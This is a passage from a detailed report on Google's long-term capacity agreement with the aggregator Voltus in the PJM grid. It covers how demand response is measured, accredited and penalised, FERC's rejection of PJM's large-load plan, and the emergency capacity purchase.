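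The comparison makes most sense for large batteries, because a factory pays most of their cost upfront and earns it back over many years, whereas shifting a production run requires little new equipment. If a battery's income came from the auction, a lender in early December 2026 would know PJM's price only through May 2029. PJM's $175 price floor for 2028/29 would guarantee a little under $64,000 per megawatt-year, and FERC has approved a floor for only one more auction, covering the year to May 2030. After that, the price could return to $325 or fall back toward $29, and a cautious lender would have to assume something close to the lower figure.

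A contract running from 2027 through 2040 could replace that guess with about 13 years of agreed payments, if it fixes the price. Voltus made a similar case to PJM's board in June, writing that batteries at businesses are difficult to finance on the auction's short-term prices. Voltus had a reason to stress the difficulty, because it was asking for easier access to PJM's 15-year backstop contracts, but the auction's price history supports its claim.

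A long contract with Google also solves a timing problem. PJM's draft rules for the backstop required aggregators to sign customers to 15-year contracts before they could compete. Voltus objected that customers will not sign until they know the price, which the aggregator learns only from the result of the competition. With Google's commitment, Voltus can offer a factory definite terms before installing the battery. Voltus says it can bring demand response and small local resources into service in 3 to 24 months, compared with the 44 months PJM gives for a new power plant.

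A bank would notice several differences from a wind farm's power purchase agreement. A wind farm's owner usually signs that agreement itself, whereas Google has a contract with Voltus, which has separate contracts with thousands of customers. A bank lending to a factory for a battery would depend on Voltus to pass on Google's money until 2040, and Voltus is a much smaller company than Google. The factory could also close. A wind farm's output is metered, but the value of the battery's capacity depends partly on a rating that PJM can change. Voltus may have agreed to absorb such a change, but a bank would want to know whether Voltus could afford to.

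Capacity payments also might not cover the whole cost of a battery. On the podcast, Shah said that a long-term contract with a technology company provides only one of a battery's six sources of revenue, and that the other five depend on market prices. For example, a battery might lower its owner's peak charges or earn money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. Google's contract makes one part of the battery's income more predictable, but a lender still has to assess the rest.

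Shah strongly supports virtual power plants, but he said the contracts he saw at the loan office, where he met more than 50 companies in the field, were "not bankable". The June agreement between Google and Voltus may have looked like a power purchase agreement on paper, as Golin said, but its three-year term was too short to pay off most batteries. The extension through 2040 brings it much closer to the contracts that financed wind and solar. Neither Google nor Voltus has yet announced a battery loan secured by the agreement.

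## How PJM measures and pays for demand response

Voltus can supply accredited megawatts for Google only if PJM accepts cuts in electricity use by Voltus's customers as capacity. PJM's rules determine how large a cut each customer can pledge and how PJM checks that the customer delivered it.

In emergency demand response, a customer commits for a whole delivery year to cut its electricity use when PJM calls. It earns capacity payments for being ready, whether or not PJM calls, and energy payments for the power it saves when called. Economic demand response is voluntary. A customer offers a cut at a price it chooses, and PJM accepts the offer if the wholesale price is higher. The customer then earns energy payments but no capacity payments. Customers can take part in both. According to PJM's *Demand Response* (2026), neither kind includes reductions that follow a customer's normal operating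 patterns.

Google is paying for capacity, so the emergency rules matter most for its project. *Load Management and PRD Event Performance Education* (Langbein, 2025), a briefing for PJM's members, explains that PJM divides customers under these rules into two groups. Those that rely on backup generators with permits to run only in a declared grid emergency register as "emergency" resources. Everyone else registers as "pre-emergency", and PJM calls them first, before it runs short of reserves. The term "emergency demand response" usually covers both groups. Google has ruled out fossil-fueled generators, so the customers in its project would probably all register as "pre-emergency".

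### What a factory pledges

Suppose Voltus recruits a factory near Baltimore. The factory's peak load contribution, typically based on its use in the region's five highest-demand hours, is 10 megawatts. The factory agrees to drop to 6 megawatts whenever PJM calls. This is its firm service level. The capacity it can sell is the difference:

Pledge = peak load contribution − firm service level = 10 − 6 = 4 megawatts

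These examples leave out a small adjustment PJM makes for power lost in the lines. The factory needs a meter that records its hourly use to within 2%. It also makes a separate pledge for winter, based on its winter peak. Voltus can sell year-round capacity only up to the lower of its customers' total summer and winter pledges. A factory that runs the same way all year loses nothing under this rule, but a business that mainly cuts back on air conditioning does.

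An aggregator can sell capacity in the auction before it has recruited the customers who will provide it. PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has objected to this since 2016. Its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) again recommended that aggregators sign contracts with specific customers at least six months before an auction, but PJM has not adopted this. Instead, PJM charges an aggregator that registers too few customers by the delivery year. The charge per megawatt-day is the capacity price plus 20% or $20, whichever is greater. At a capacity price of $325, the charge is $390, so an aggregator that was 100 megawatts short would lose the $32,500 a day it expected to earn and pay another $6,500 a day.

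PJM multiplies the factory's 4-megawatt pledge by the accreditation rating for demand response, which is 91% for 2028/29. The pledge therefore counts as 3.64 megawatts. At the July auction price, that capacity is worth about $432,000 a year, which the factory and Voltus would share.

### Why the accreditation rating rose

The rating has changed substantially in a short time. The table combines the ratings with the amounts in PJM's July auction report and leaves out utilities that supply their own capacity.

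| Delivery year | Rating for demand response | Pledges offered (MW) | Accredited MW accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 77% | 8,010 | 6,065 |
| 2026/27 | 69% | 8,020 | 5,531 |
| 2027/28 | 92% | 7,938 | 7,299 |
| 2028/29 | 91% | 7,714 | 7,017 |

The 77% comes from Langbein, and the auction for that year seems to have used 76%. The 69% comes from PJM (2025).

Customers pledged 82 fewer megawatts of demand response in the auction for 2027/28 than in the one for 2026/27, as the table shows, but PJM credited them with 1,768 more because the rules had changed. That increase is larger than Google's entire agreement with Voltus.

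Until the end of May 2027, customers have to respond only between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. from May through October, and between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the other months. Some of the high-risk hours that determine the rating fall outside this window, on winter nights and early mornings. If a fifth of the risk fell outside the window, for example, even customers who responded perfectly would help with only four-fifths of the risk.

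In May 2025 FERC approved a proposal to extend the window to every hour of the year, the American Public Power Association reported. The new hours apply from June 2027. PJM also revised its estimate of how much customers can cut in winter, and it lists both changes as reasons its newer ratings differ from those for 2026/27, so the longer hours account for only part of the 23-point rise. The longer hours also require participating factories to respond at times the old window excluded, such as 5 a.m. in January.

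Demand response now outranks most power plants. PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction* puts it behind only nuclear plants, at 96%, and utilities' diesel generators, at 93%. An efficient gas plant of the combined-cycle type gets 78%. (ELCC stands for effective load carrying capability, the method behind the ratings.)

PJM expects the rating for demand response to fall to 84% in 2030/31 and 75% in 2036/37, then stay close to that level through 2042/43, according to its *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*. These estimates are not binding, but they cover the whole life of Google's agreement. If the rating fell from 91% to 75%, Voltus would have to recruit another 251 megawatts of flexibility to keep delivering 1,070 accredited megawatts.

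### Tests and calls

By default, a customer must respond within 30 minutes of PJM's call. Customers who need longer can register for 60 or 120 minutes. PJM calls on customers by zone, which is usually the territory of one utility, or by a smaller area within a zone.

Every year PJM tests customers it has not called in a serious emergency. A test lasts two hours and can fall in any season. In Langbein's example, PJM first tells aggregators which zones it will test and gives them ten possible dates. It confirms the date by 10 a.m. the day before and gives the usual notice on the day itself. An aggregator whose customers deliver more than 75% of their pledges in a zone can schedule its own retest to improve the score. Others can ask PJM for one more attempt.

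This test is lenient because a plant manager who knows the date can move a production run or check that equipment is ready. A real call gives less warning and usually lasts longer, although PJM often posts an alert the day before. At 1 p.m. on 24 June 2025, PJM told customers around Baltimore who get two hours' notice to cut their power use by 3 p.m., and it did not release them until 10 p.m.

Before a call, the aggregator tells PJM how much it expects demand to fall in each zone. PJM's operators use these estimates to decide how many customers they need. The aggregator is supposed to enter zero for a site that is already using little power and will not go lower, because the operators want to know how far demand will fall from its current level.

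### Two ways to measure a cut

PJM uses a different question to decide whether a customer has met its capacity commitment. It compares the customer's metered use with its peak load contribution, which dates from before the call:

Capacity performance = (peak load contribution − metered use) ÷ (peak load contribution − firm service level)

Energy payments depend on the customer baseline, an hour-by-hour estimate of what the customer would have used if PJM had not called:

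Energy reduction = customer baseline − metered use

Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to use the baseline for capacity as well. Monitoring Analytics' *January 25, 2026, Pre-Emergency Load Management Performance FAQ* (2026) sets out its preferred formula for summer, with a modified version for winter:

Monitor's measure = (customer baseline − metered use) ÷ (customer baseline − firm service level)

The choice of formula matters a lot for the Baltimore factory. In each row below, its peak load contribution is 10 megawatts, its firm service level is 6 megawatts, and the baseline is correct.

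| What the factory does | Use without a call (MW) | Metered use (MW) | Real cut (MW) | PJM's capacity measure | Monitor's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops to the level it pledged | 9 | 6 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Stops a megawatt short | 9 | 7 | 2 | 75% | 67% |
| Ignores the call | 9 | 9 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Was already half shut down | 5 | 5 | 0 | 125% | no cut expected |

PJM's formula gives the factory a quarter of full credit for ignoring the call, because it was using less than its peak that afternoon. If half the factory was shut for repairs, it gets 125% of full credit, again without responding to the call. Monitoring Analytics gives the example of a store that closes on Sundays. If PJM called on a Sunday, it would count the store as exceeding its commitment. That is hard to reconcile with PJM's statement that demand response excludes normal operating patterns.

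PJM's formula arguably works as a check on the original agreement. The factory promised to take no more than 6 megawatts from PJM in an emergency, and at 5 megawatts it has kept that promise. But an operator short of power at 3 p.m. needs demand to fall from its current level, and a factory already half shut cannot help with that.

PJM's method of combining customers inflates the result further. If a customer uses more than its peak load contribution, PJM counts its reduction as zero rather than as a negative number. Monitoring Analytics illustrates this with two sites, each with a peak load contribution and a baseline of 15 megawatts, and each pledging to drop to zero. During the call, one uses 10 megawatts and the other uses 25. Together they increase demand by 5 megawatts when they were supposed to reduce it by 30. PJM counts 5 megawatts for the first site and nothing for the second, which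 gives a performance of 17%. Counting the second site's increase would give minus 17%.

For a call in January 2026, PJM calculated that customers had delivered about 100% of what they owed, and the monitor calculated 58%.

The monitor's formula depends on an accurate baseline, and the baseline can also be wrong. If PJM set the factory's baseline at 10 megawatts when it would really have used 9, a drop to 6 would look like a 4-megawatt cut instead of 3. Over a five-hour call at $1,100 per megawatt-hour, the factory would receive $22,000 for a reduction that should have earned $16,500. An 11% error in the baseline would overstate the cut by a third, because the same 1-megawatt error is a larger share of the cut than of the baseline.

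### What PJM pays and what it charges

A customer sets its own price for the energy it saves in an emergency, up to a cap that depends on its notice period. The cap is $1,100 per megawatt-hour with two hours' notice, $1,425 with one hour and $1,849 with 30 minutes. Most customers seem to ask for close to their cap. Monitoring Analytics' *Summer 2025 Demand Response Performance* (2025) gives an average price of about $1,130 across the calls in June and July 2025, and total energy payments of $58.3 million.

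The wholesale energy price was usually far below that. On 29 July 2025 it averaged $189, so PJM paid customers the difference, which accounted for $18 million of the day's $21.6 million in payments. Companies that buy power in PJM's real-time market share the cost in proportion to their net purchases. Since 2010, Monitoring Analytics has recommended that PJM stop letting customers set a minimum price and instead pay them the market price minus the generation part of their retail rate.

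Aggregators have 60 days after a call to submit meter data for energy payments, and the payments can take longer to arrive. PJM paid for the June 2025 calls in its September bill.

Penalties are heaviest in the most serious emergencies, which PJM calls Performance Assessment Intervals. A customer that falls short in one owes about $2,300 for each missing megawatt-hour, according to Langbein's estimate for 2027/28. These emergencies are rare, and none of the calls in the summer of 2025 qualified. A customer that ignores PJM's call at any other time currently pays no penalty, but if it fails its yearly test, it owes roughly the capacity price plus 20% for each missing megawatt.

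Starting in June 2028, PJM will charge for missed cuts in less serious events at half the full penalty rate, under a rule FERC (2026) approved. PJM chose half because it expects these events to be less stressful for the grid and perhaps twice as common. A customer's total penalties for a year cannot exceed 1.5 times its capacity revenue at the auction price. Google's first megawatts are due in 2027, so for up to a year and a half Voltus could miss cuts in less serious events without owing PJM anything, though its contract with Google may include separate penalties.

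Even the new charge may be too small. Monitoring Analytics warned that a customer could ignore every call, pay the penalties and still make a profit. In the summer of 2025, PJM called customers in the Baltimore factory's zone on six days, for a total of about 36 hours with two-hour notice. If the factory ignored all of those calls under the new rules, PJM's formula would still credit it with 1 of its 4 megawatts. At $1,150 per megawatt-hour, half of Langbein's estimate, the penalty on the other 3 would be about $126,000. The factory and its aggregator would keep the remaining $306,000 of capacity revenue. PJM would have to call for about 125 hours before the penalties used up the whole payment.

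Monitoring Analytics would rather PJM cut a customer's capacity payments in proportion to its shortfall until the customer performs in a call or a test. It also objects to the new rules for penalty money, under which PJM first pays customers that exceeded their pledges. Those customers could include the store that was closed anyway. Load-serving entities, which paid for the capacity, receive only what is left.

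### A group of homes

Homes follow the same basic rules, but their cuts are smaller and harder to measure. Suppose Voltus can adjust the thermostats of 10,000 homes, each with a peak load contribution of 3 kilowatts, and each home pledges to drop to 2 kilowatts. The group can sell 10 megawatts of summer capacity, which counts as 9.1 megawatts in 2028/29. It earns about $1.08 million, or $108 per home, before Voltus takes its share.

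If the homes have gas heating, their thermostats can save very little electricity in winter, and Voltus would have to sell most of the 10 megawatts as summer-only capacity. PJM accepts a summer offer only if it can match the offer with a winter one. For 2028/29, PJM matched all 330 megawatts of summer-only demand response with extra winter capacity from power plants. Another 870 megawatts of winter capacity went unmatched, so there is room for more summer-only programs.

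Now suppose PJM calls on an unusually hot afternoon, and each home uses 2.2 kilowatts instead of the 3.2 it would have used otherwise. Every home has cut the kilowatt it pledged, for a total of 10 megawatts. PJM's capacity formula measures the cut from 3 kilowatts, so it counts only 8 megawatts and the group falls short of its pledge. If the energy formula's baseline is a little too high, at 3.5 kilowatts, that formula counts 13 megawatts. The baseline is only 9% too high, but it overstates the cut by 30%.

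Voltus also has to obtain the readings. For homes without meters that record hourly use, PJM lets an aggregator that directly controls the devices measure a sample and apply the result to the whole group. PJM's Manual 19 requires a random sample of at least 75 homes, and the estimate must have a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true cut. In a simple random sample, 75 homes are enough only if the standard deviation of their cuts is no more than about half the average cut. If the standard deviation equals the average, the aggregator needs about 270 homes.

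Aggregators cannot use sampling for homes with smart meters. They must submit hourly data for every account, and the utility holds that data. Shah described one case of this problem in New Jersey. Voltus and Mission:data, a group that campaigns for access to energy data, filed a complaint about the rule with FERC in October 2025. FERC's *Order Granting Complaint in Part and Establishing Paper Hearing Procedures* (2026) describes the problems they had at eight utilities. Voltus had signed up nearly 20,000 homes in the territory of Commonwealth Edison, which serves the Chicago area, but the utility's bulk data did not identify the customers. Its online tool for suppliers handled only 10 accounts at a time, so the whole group would need 2,000 requests. Two utilities owned by American Electric Power charged $50 per request, which can be more than a home earns in a year.

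FERC rejected a similar complaint from another aggregator in 2024 for lack of evidence, but in July 2026 it found the rule unjust and unreasonable because aggregators could not realistically get the data. PJM and the market monitor argued that more sampling would make measurements less accurate. FERC agreed that sampling is less accurate than using every meter, but noted that PJM already accepts it for some homes and that grid operators in New York and California use the same standard.

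Voltus also submitted a paper showing that errors in individual meters largely cancel out across 100 or more homes. This is correct but irrelevant to sampling, because an aggregator that samples has no readings from most of its homes. FERC's comparison with existing practice is the stronger argument.

The ruling did not take effect immediately because FERC first has to decide what will replace the old rule, Canary Media reported. Voltus wants aggregators to be allowed to use sampling if they swear that the data is not reasonably available. It estimates that smart thermostats alone could provide at least 4.9 gigawatts in PJM if homes could take part. Voltus would profit from that capacity, so its estimate may be too high, but even a quarter of it would be more than Google has agreed to fund.

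### Batteries that send power to the grid

A home battery can count as demand response if it powers the home and reduces what the home draws from the grid. The pledge formula limits how much of the battery's output counts. A home with a peak load contribution of 3 kilowatts and a battery that can deliver 5 kilowatts can pledge at most 3, because its use can't fall below zero. The battery could send the other 2 kilowatts to neighbors, but FERC describes PJM's emergency program as limited to load reductions, so there is no obvious way to sell them there.

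The length of a call matters too. If each battery stores 12 kilowatt-hours, it can supply 3 kilowatts for four hours. In a seven-hour call like the one on 24 June 2025, it could sustain only 1.7 kilowatts. An aggregator that pledged the full 3 megawatts for the group would get credit for 2.73 megawatts at the demand-response rating, then fail to deliver in the last three hours of a seven-hour call. PJM rates a four-hour battery connected directly to the grid at 59%, or 1.77 megawatts of credit for 3 megawatts of batteries, partly because it allows for the chance that the battery will run out. PJM expects that rating to fall to 19% by 2042/43.

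FERC's Order 2222, issued in 2020, is supposed to open the market to batteries that export power. It requires grid operators to let aggregators combine small generators, batteries and demand response into one resource. That resource can sell both the power it exports and the power it avoids using, and it can operate at any time, not only when PJM declares an emergency. Voltus and Mission:data told FERC that PJM will not implement the rules until 1 February 2028. Batteries that join Google's project before then will probably have to qualify as ordinary demand response.

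The July 2026 auction, for the year starting in June 2028, was the first to accept these mixed groups, but it received no offers from them. One obstacle is metering, because the rules for mixed groups have much the same data requirement that FERC found unjust for emergency demand response. FERC's July ruling covered only the emergency program.

PJM's market monitor wants to require all members of a mixed group to connect at the same point on the grid, and to limit each group to 5 megawatts, which would split a 1,070-megawatt project into at least 214 groups. PJM has partly adopted the location rule but has not adopted the size limit. The rules for ordinary demand response are much looser, and a single group of small customers can be spread across a whole utility zone. That makes recruiting easier, but PJM cannot direct the cuts to the place where the grid needs them.

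### The size of the market

PJM secured 7,365 accredited megawatts of demand response for 2028/29, including 347 from utilities that supply their own capacity. That was 277 megawatts fewer than the year before, even though PJM accepted every megawatt offered in the auction and the price was at its cap. Roughly three-quarters of the decline came from smaller pledges and the rest from the slightly lower accreditation rating. If all 1,170 megawatts of Google's agreement are accredited and new, they would add about 16% to the total.

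By contrast, demand response revenue rose more than 240%, from $153.7 million in 2024 to $523.6 million in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics. Emergency demand response accounted for 88%, or $460.3 million, including the energy payments for the summer's calls. Economic demand response earned $24.1 million, less than 5%. The rest came from short-notice reserves and from regulation, the constant small adjustments that keep the grid in balance.

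Higher capacity prices caused most of the increase, and they apply to all of 2026. At the auction prices and amounts, capacity payments alone should total about $640 million that year.

Most of this money goes through a few companies. The four largest aggregators hold 87% of the demand response committed for 2025/26. *2026 Demand Response Operations Markets Activity Report* (McAnany, 2026) lists 20,883 sites in the emergency program that year, with a total of 8,821 megawatts, and 1,543 sites in the economic program. Most of the economic sites were also in the emergency program. The average emergency site can cut about 420 kilowatts. At that size, Voltus would need about 2,800 sites to supply the 1,070 megawatts it added for Google in October, or nearly 1.2 million homes at one kilowatt each.

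## The dispute over making data centers supply their own capacity

A data center already pays for capacity through its electricity rates, so it has no obvious reason to buy more from Voltus. For much of 2026, PJM was preparing a plan that would have given new data centers a reason. During a shortage, those that had brought enough new capacity would have kept running, while PJM would have cut power to the others before calling on demand response. FERC rejected most of this plan on 9 October, 13 days before Google and Voltus announced their larger agreement.

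### The January proposals and the White House pledge

In a joint statement of principles in January 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM to hold an emergency power auction and change its market rules to reduce electricity costs, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026). PJM's board responded on 16 January by ordering an emergency purchase of capacity and proposing new terms for customers above 50 megawatts. Under the proposal, described in Energy Central's *PJM board calls for backstop auction in data center interconnection plan*, customers that brought their own generation would connect faster, while those that relied on the grid would face power cuts in a shortage.

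The word "generation" mattered to Voltus because the factories and thermostats it relies on reduce demand rather than generate electricity. By July, PJM had changed the word to "capacity" and explicitly included demand response.

In March the White House published the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment by companies to build, bring or buy the new generation and electricity they need, and to add capacity that benefits the wider public. Google's agreement could help meet the second commitment, but it pays for little or no new generation, so a strict reader might not count it toward the first. The Department of Energy used broader language in October, urging that large loads be allowed to build, bring or buy "capacity", but in the same statement Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of large users paying for "reliable new power generation".

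### Which data centers would have lost power first

PJM filed its plan, called Interim Resource Adequacy Service, with FERC on 13 August. Data centers account for 30 of the 32 gigawatts of demand growth that PJM forecast for 2024 to 2030, the American Public Power Association reported from the filing. PJM's board argued that large customers who arrive without enough supply should not make power less reliable for everyone else.

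The board set out the details in July in PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026). The plan covered any site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, so it could apply to a large steel mill as well as a data center. Only demand that started after 1 June 2027 counted as new. If a 30-megawatt site grew to 60 megawatts after that date, the added 30 megawatts would count as new.

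Under the plan, PJM would set a yearly limit on how much demand it could cut. The limit would be either its capacity shortage or the amount of new demand with no new capacity behind it ("uncovered" demand), whichever was smaller. If PJM were 4,000 megawatts short and had 8,000 megawatts of uncovered demand, each utility zone would have to be ready to cut half of its uncovered demand. With the same shortage but only 2,000 megawatts of uncovered demand, all of that demand would be subject to cuts, and PJM would still be short.

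PJM would assign a number of megawatts to each zone, and the local utility and the state would decide which data centers had to reduce their use. In an emergency, the utility would have 10 minutes to complete the cut. A data center with backup generators could switch to them and keep running if its permits allowed.

The cuts to data centers without their own capacity would come just before PJM called on "pre-emergency" demand response customers, who would probably include the homes and factories in Google's agreement. PJM called on pre-emergency customers around Baltimore on six days in the summer of 2025. If the plan had been in force, PJM would have turned to those data centers first and might not have needed the other customers.

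Other customers in the zone would also have paid data centers for each cut, at half of PJM's full penalty rate. Based on PJM's estimate of that rate for 2027/28, a 100-megawatt data center that shut down for five hours would have received about $575,000. PJM justified the payment as compensation for protecting those customers, but it fits poorly with the aim of making data centers responsible for their own demand.

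PJM also wanted to leave additional large loads out of its forecasts for later auctions until enough new supply was offered to cover them. That would have reduced the capacity other customers had to buy. After FERC rejected the plan, the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked for something similar in November.

### What counted as new capacity

PJM would have accepted new power plants, upgrades to existing ones, and retired plants returned to service, but not plants whose owners had postponed closing them.

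A data center would need accredited capacity equal to its new demand multiplied by the factor PJM uses for the whole region, about 0.94 for 2028/29. A 100-megawatt data center would need 94 accredited megawatts. Demand response is rated at 91%, so Voltus would have to find customers who could cut their use by about 103 megawatts. If all 1,170 megawatts in Google's agreement were accredited and met PJM's test, they could cover about 1,245 megawatts of data centers. Google could spread those data centers over several sites anywhere in PJM, although states and utilities could add their own location rules.

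Under PJM's test, demand response from a home or factory would count as new if nobody had registered the site for demand response in PJM in either 2026/27 or 2027/28. If somebody had, only the extra capacity from a new battery or generator would count. This would have prevented an aggregator from relabeling a factory already in PJM's program as new capacity for a data center.

Read literally, the test would also have excluded some of Google's own capacity. A factory that Voltus registers for the delivery year beginning in June 2027 would have failed, even if it had never taken part in demand response before Google's funding. A new battery at the factory would still have qualified.

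PJM counted demand response only if it was committed through a capacity auction, and for 10 years the seller had to accept whatever price the auction set. Google's payment would then have come on top of the auction revenue. That arrangement conflicts with Guernsey's plan to sell the capacity outside the market.

Some of the terms were generous to data centers. In its August filing, PJM (2026) proposed to set the accredited value in the first year of an arrangement and then hold it constant. If the rating for demand response later fell from 91% to 75%, as PJM expects by 2036/37, the actual accredited value of those 103 megawatts of cuts would fall from about 94 megawatts to 77. The data center would keep its full protection, and the region would need another 17 megawatts from elsewhere. Under the July terms, the data center would also stay on if the factories ignored PJM's call to cut their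 use, although the aggregator might owe penalties.

### Why FERC rejected the plan

FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry to track these customers. It rejected the interim service and the rules for bringing new capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's blog, FERC rejected them because parts of the plan appeared to be outside its jurisdiction and PJM had not shown that the rest was just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination.

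The jurisdictional problem arises because federal law has FERC regulate wholesale sales and transmission between states, while the states regulate service to retail customers. A data center that buys from a utility is a retail customer, even if it uses as much power as a city. PJM tried to stay within federal jurisdiction by assigning cuts to zones and letting others choose which customers to cut. But utilities would have had to run the program, and they could only have made the cuts PJM assigned by cutting retail customers. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported that FERC concluded the plan intruded on the states' authority.

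Federal law also bars grid operators from treating similar customers differently without a good reason. Under PJM's plan, a 60-megawatt data center that opened in May 2027 would be safe from the special cuts, while an identical one next door that opened in July could lose power. PJM argued that the later customer added to an existing shortage. This is a serious argument, but every customer who uses power at the peak contributes to the shortage, including the data center that opened in May. FERC found that PJM had not justified the differences in its plan, so PJM could try again with a better case.

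The ruling leaves the question largely to the states, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A state can tell its utilities to connect data centers only if they bring their own capacity, or to offer them a lower rate if they accept power cuts. Google could face up to 14 sets of rules in PJM, counting the District of Columbia, and a Voltus contract might satisfy only some of them.

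### FERC's June order and PJM's November filing

In October 2025 the Department of Energy directed FERC to consider new rules that would connect large loads, such as data centers, faster. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 by ordering six grid operators, including PJM, to justify their existing rules or propose changes within 60 days, according to the law firm White & Case. Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte warned FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to find them.

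The June order and the October ruling are easier to reconcile than they look because the Department of Energy's request was about connecting large customers to the transmission system, while PJM's plan determined when a utility would have to stop serving some of them. Ratepayer advocates from five states objected that the June order did not address who pays for the grid upgrades data centers need, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*.

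PJM and other major grid operators filed proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single year-long review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, bring-your-own-capacity rules and clearer costs, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). A joint study could help a company that wants to build a data center and a gas plant at the same time. It would do less for Google's agreement with Voltus, which relies on homes and factories already connected to the grid.

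### The emergency purchase and who pays for it

The January proposals also led to the Reliability Backstop Procurement, PJM's emergency purchase for 2028/29. PJM would pay at most $555 per megawatt-day on average, which is 71% above the July auction's price cap and close to the price PJM got when it re-ran the auction without the cap. At that limit, 6,831 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion a year, before subtracting any revenue the capacity earned elsewhere.

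PJM planned to start taking offers on 30 September. The day before, FERC accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months. It ordered a written hearing on how to divide the cost, how much collateral load-serving entities must post, and what happens to a company's obligations if it leaves PJM. It also encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a better proposal. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reported that FERC's main concern was the division of costs.

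Under the original plan, each zone's share of the cost would depend on its forecast growth and stay fixed for 15 years, according to PJM (2026). Suppose PJM bought 1,000 megawatts at the $555 limit, for about $203 million a year. A zone with three-quarters of the expected growth would owe $152 million. If developers canceled most of its data centers and the zone ended up with only half the region's growth, its share based on actual growth would be about $101 million, but it would still owe $152 million every year. Its remaining customers would have to cover the difference.

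The Department of Energy asked FERC to address this risk in October. The department suggested continuously tracking whether projects open on time, shrink or disappear, so that the customers responsible can be charged for the costs (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October. The table compares it with the July version, using a timetable from PJM (2026) and the new terms from PJM Inside Lines.

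| | July plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 30 September to 21 October 2026 | 1 to 28 March 2027 |
| Selection complete | 2 December 2026 | Results on 10 May 2027 |
| Basis for each zone's share | Forecast growth in all demand, 2026 to 2028 | Firm growth in large loads, from the actual 2026 peak to the 2028/29 forecast |
| Some municipal utilities and cooperatives | Could opt out | Must take part |

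Counting only firm growth in large loads should shift more of the cost to the data centers that caused the shortage. The revision also lowers the collateral requirement and keeps a load-serving entity responsible for its charges even if it leaves PJM. Howland reported that the consultancy ICF judged the new plan less risky for utilities.

But PJM still bills load-serving entities, not data centers. States decide how those entities recover the money from their retail customers. PJM acknowledged in its original filing that the plan would work only if states prevented costs from shifting to other customers. A zone's share still depends on a forecast, although PJM will have newer information when it sets the amount in April.

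The utilities' lower forecasts have already reduced the amount of capacity PJM may need to buy. If it needs only the 630 megawatts that Jefferies considered possible, the purchase would cost about $128 million a year at the $555 limit, less than a tenth of the original amount. The lower estimate strengthens the argument that PJM was about to commit customers to 15 years of payments for data centers that were not coming on schedule. But some of those data centers may open later, and a smaller purchase for 2028/29 would not supply them in 2030.

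Private contracts for new capacity reduce the amount PJM buys, and the October plan includes rules for counting demand response toward that reduction. Google's full 1,170 megawatts would be nearly twice the Jefferies estimate, but Voltus will probably not have all of it ready by June 2028. Neither company has said whether the agreement would qualify. FERC had not announced a decision on the revised plan by early December 2026.

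### What Google gains without a rule

With PJM's plan gone, there are no special cuts for Google's agreement to protect its data centers from. The agreement makes a shortage only slightly less likely because it is small next to PJM's total requirement, and every customer in the region shares that benefit, including data centers owned by Google's competitors, so better reliability alone would hardly justify the cost.

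The backstop could provide a more direct return. Under the July version, a private contract lowered the share of the purchase assigned to the area where the data center connected. If the revised plan does the same and PJM pays the full $555, each megawatt could save the load-serving entity about $203,000 a year, more than the $119,000 an accredited megawatt earns at the July auction price. Google would benefit only if the entity passed on the savings, and the total savings available would shrink along with the purchase.

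Google probably has more to gain from utilities and state regulators. A utility that lacks capacity may agree to connect a data center sooner if Google brings some, as it agreed to do in Fort Wayne. Regulators may also be more willing to approve a project if Google shows it has paid for new supply. No utility or regulator has publicly promised anything in return for the Voltus agreement.

The agreement could also prepare Google for future rules. FERC has left PJM room to propose another plan, states can write their own, and both will probably change several times during a contract that lasts through 2040. But capacity bought early might not count under those rules. PJM's rejected plan counted only customers who had not joined demand response by a certain date. If a future rule uses a similar test with a later date, the homes and factories that Voltus enrolls for Google in 2027 could count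 as existing capacity, and Google would have to pay for more.

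## The case for the deal

Supporters, including Google, Voltus, other virtual power plant companies and clean-energy analysts, think the agreement is worthwhile even if no rule ever rewards Google for it. They argue that part of the grid's capacity goes unused for most of the year, that enrolling customers is faster and cheaper than building plants, that the money goes to local homes and businesses, and that long contracts pay for batteries nobody would otherwise buy. The arguments about unused capacity and speed mostly apply to virtual power plants in general, while those about cost, local payments and batteries depend more on prices and terms that Google and Voltus have not published.

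### A grid built for a few hours

Utilities build for the hours of highest demand, so much of their equipment is little used the rest of the time. In *The Untapped Grid*, Hledik, Lam and Peters (2026) compared average demand in 167 US transmission areas with the capacity each would need to cover its peak plus a 15% reserve. On average, the areas used about half of that capacity. Electrek's *Tesla, Google, Carrier launch coalition to save $100B+ by unlocking idle grid* (2026) cites a Duke University analysis of 22 regional power systems that put the figure at 53%.

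A data center runs day and night, and existing plants can supply it in most hours. If other customers cut their use in the few hours when those plants can't, the region can serve the data center without building a plant for those hours alone. PJM's recent experience fits this argument, since it called on customers around Baltimore to cut their use for about 36 hours in the summer of 2025, or 0.4% of the year.

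The argument assumes that shortages stay that brief. It also assumes that existing plants can produce enough energy the rest of the time, because a virtual power plant produces very little. Both assumptions weaken as more data centers connect, since each center adds to demand in every hour. Some of the spare capacity is also useful. Hledik and colleagues note that plants need time offline for maintenance and that local grid equipment needs periods of low demand to cool.

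### The estimate of $100 billion in savings

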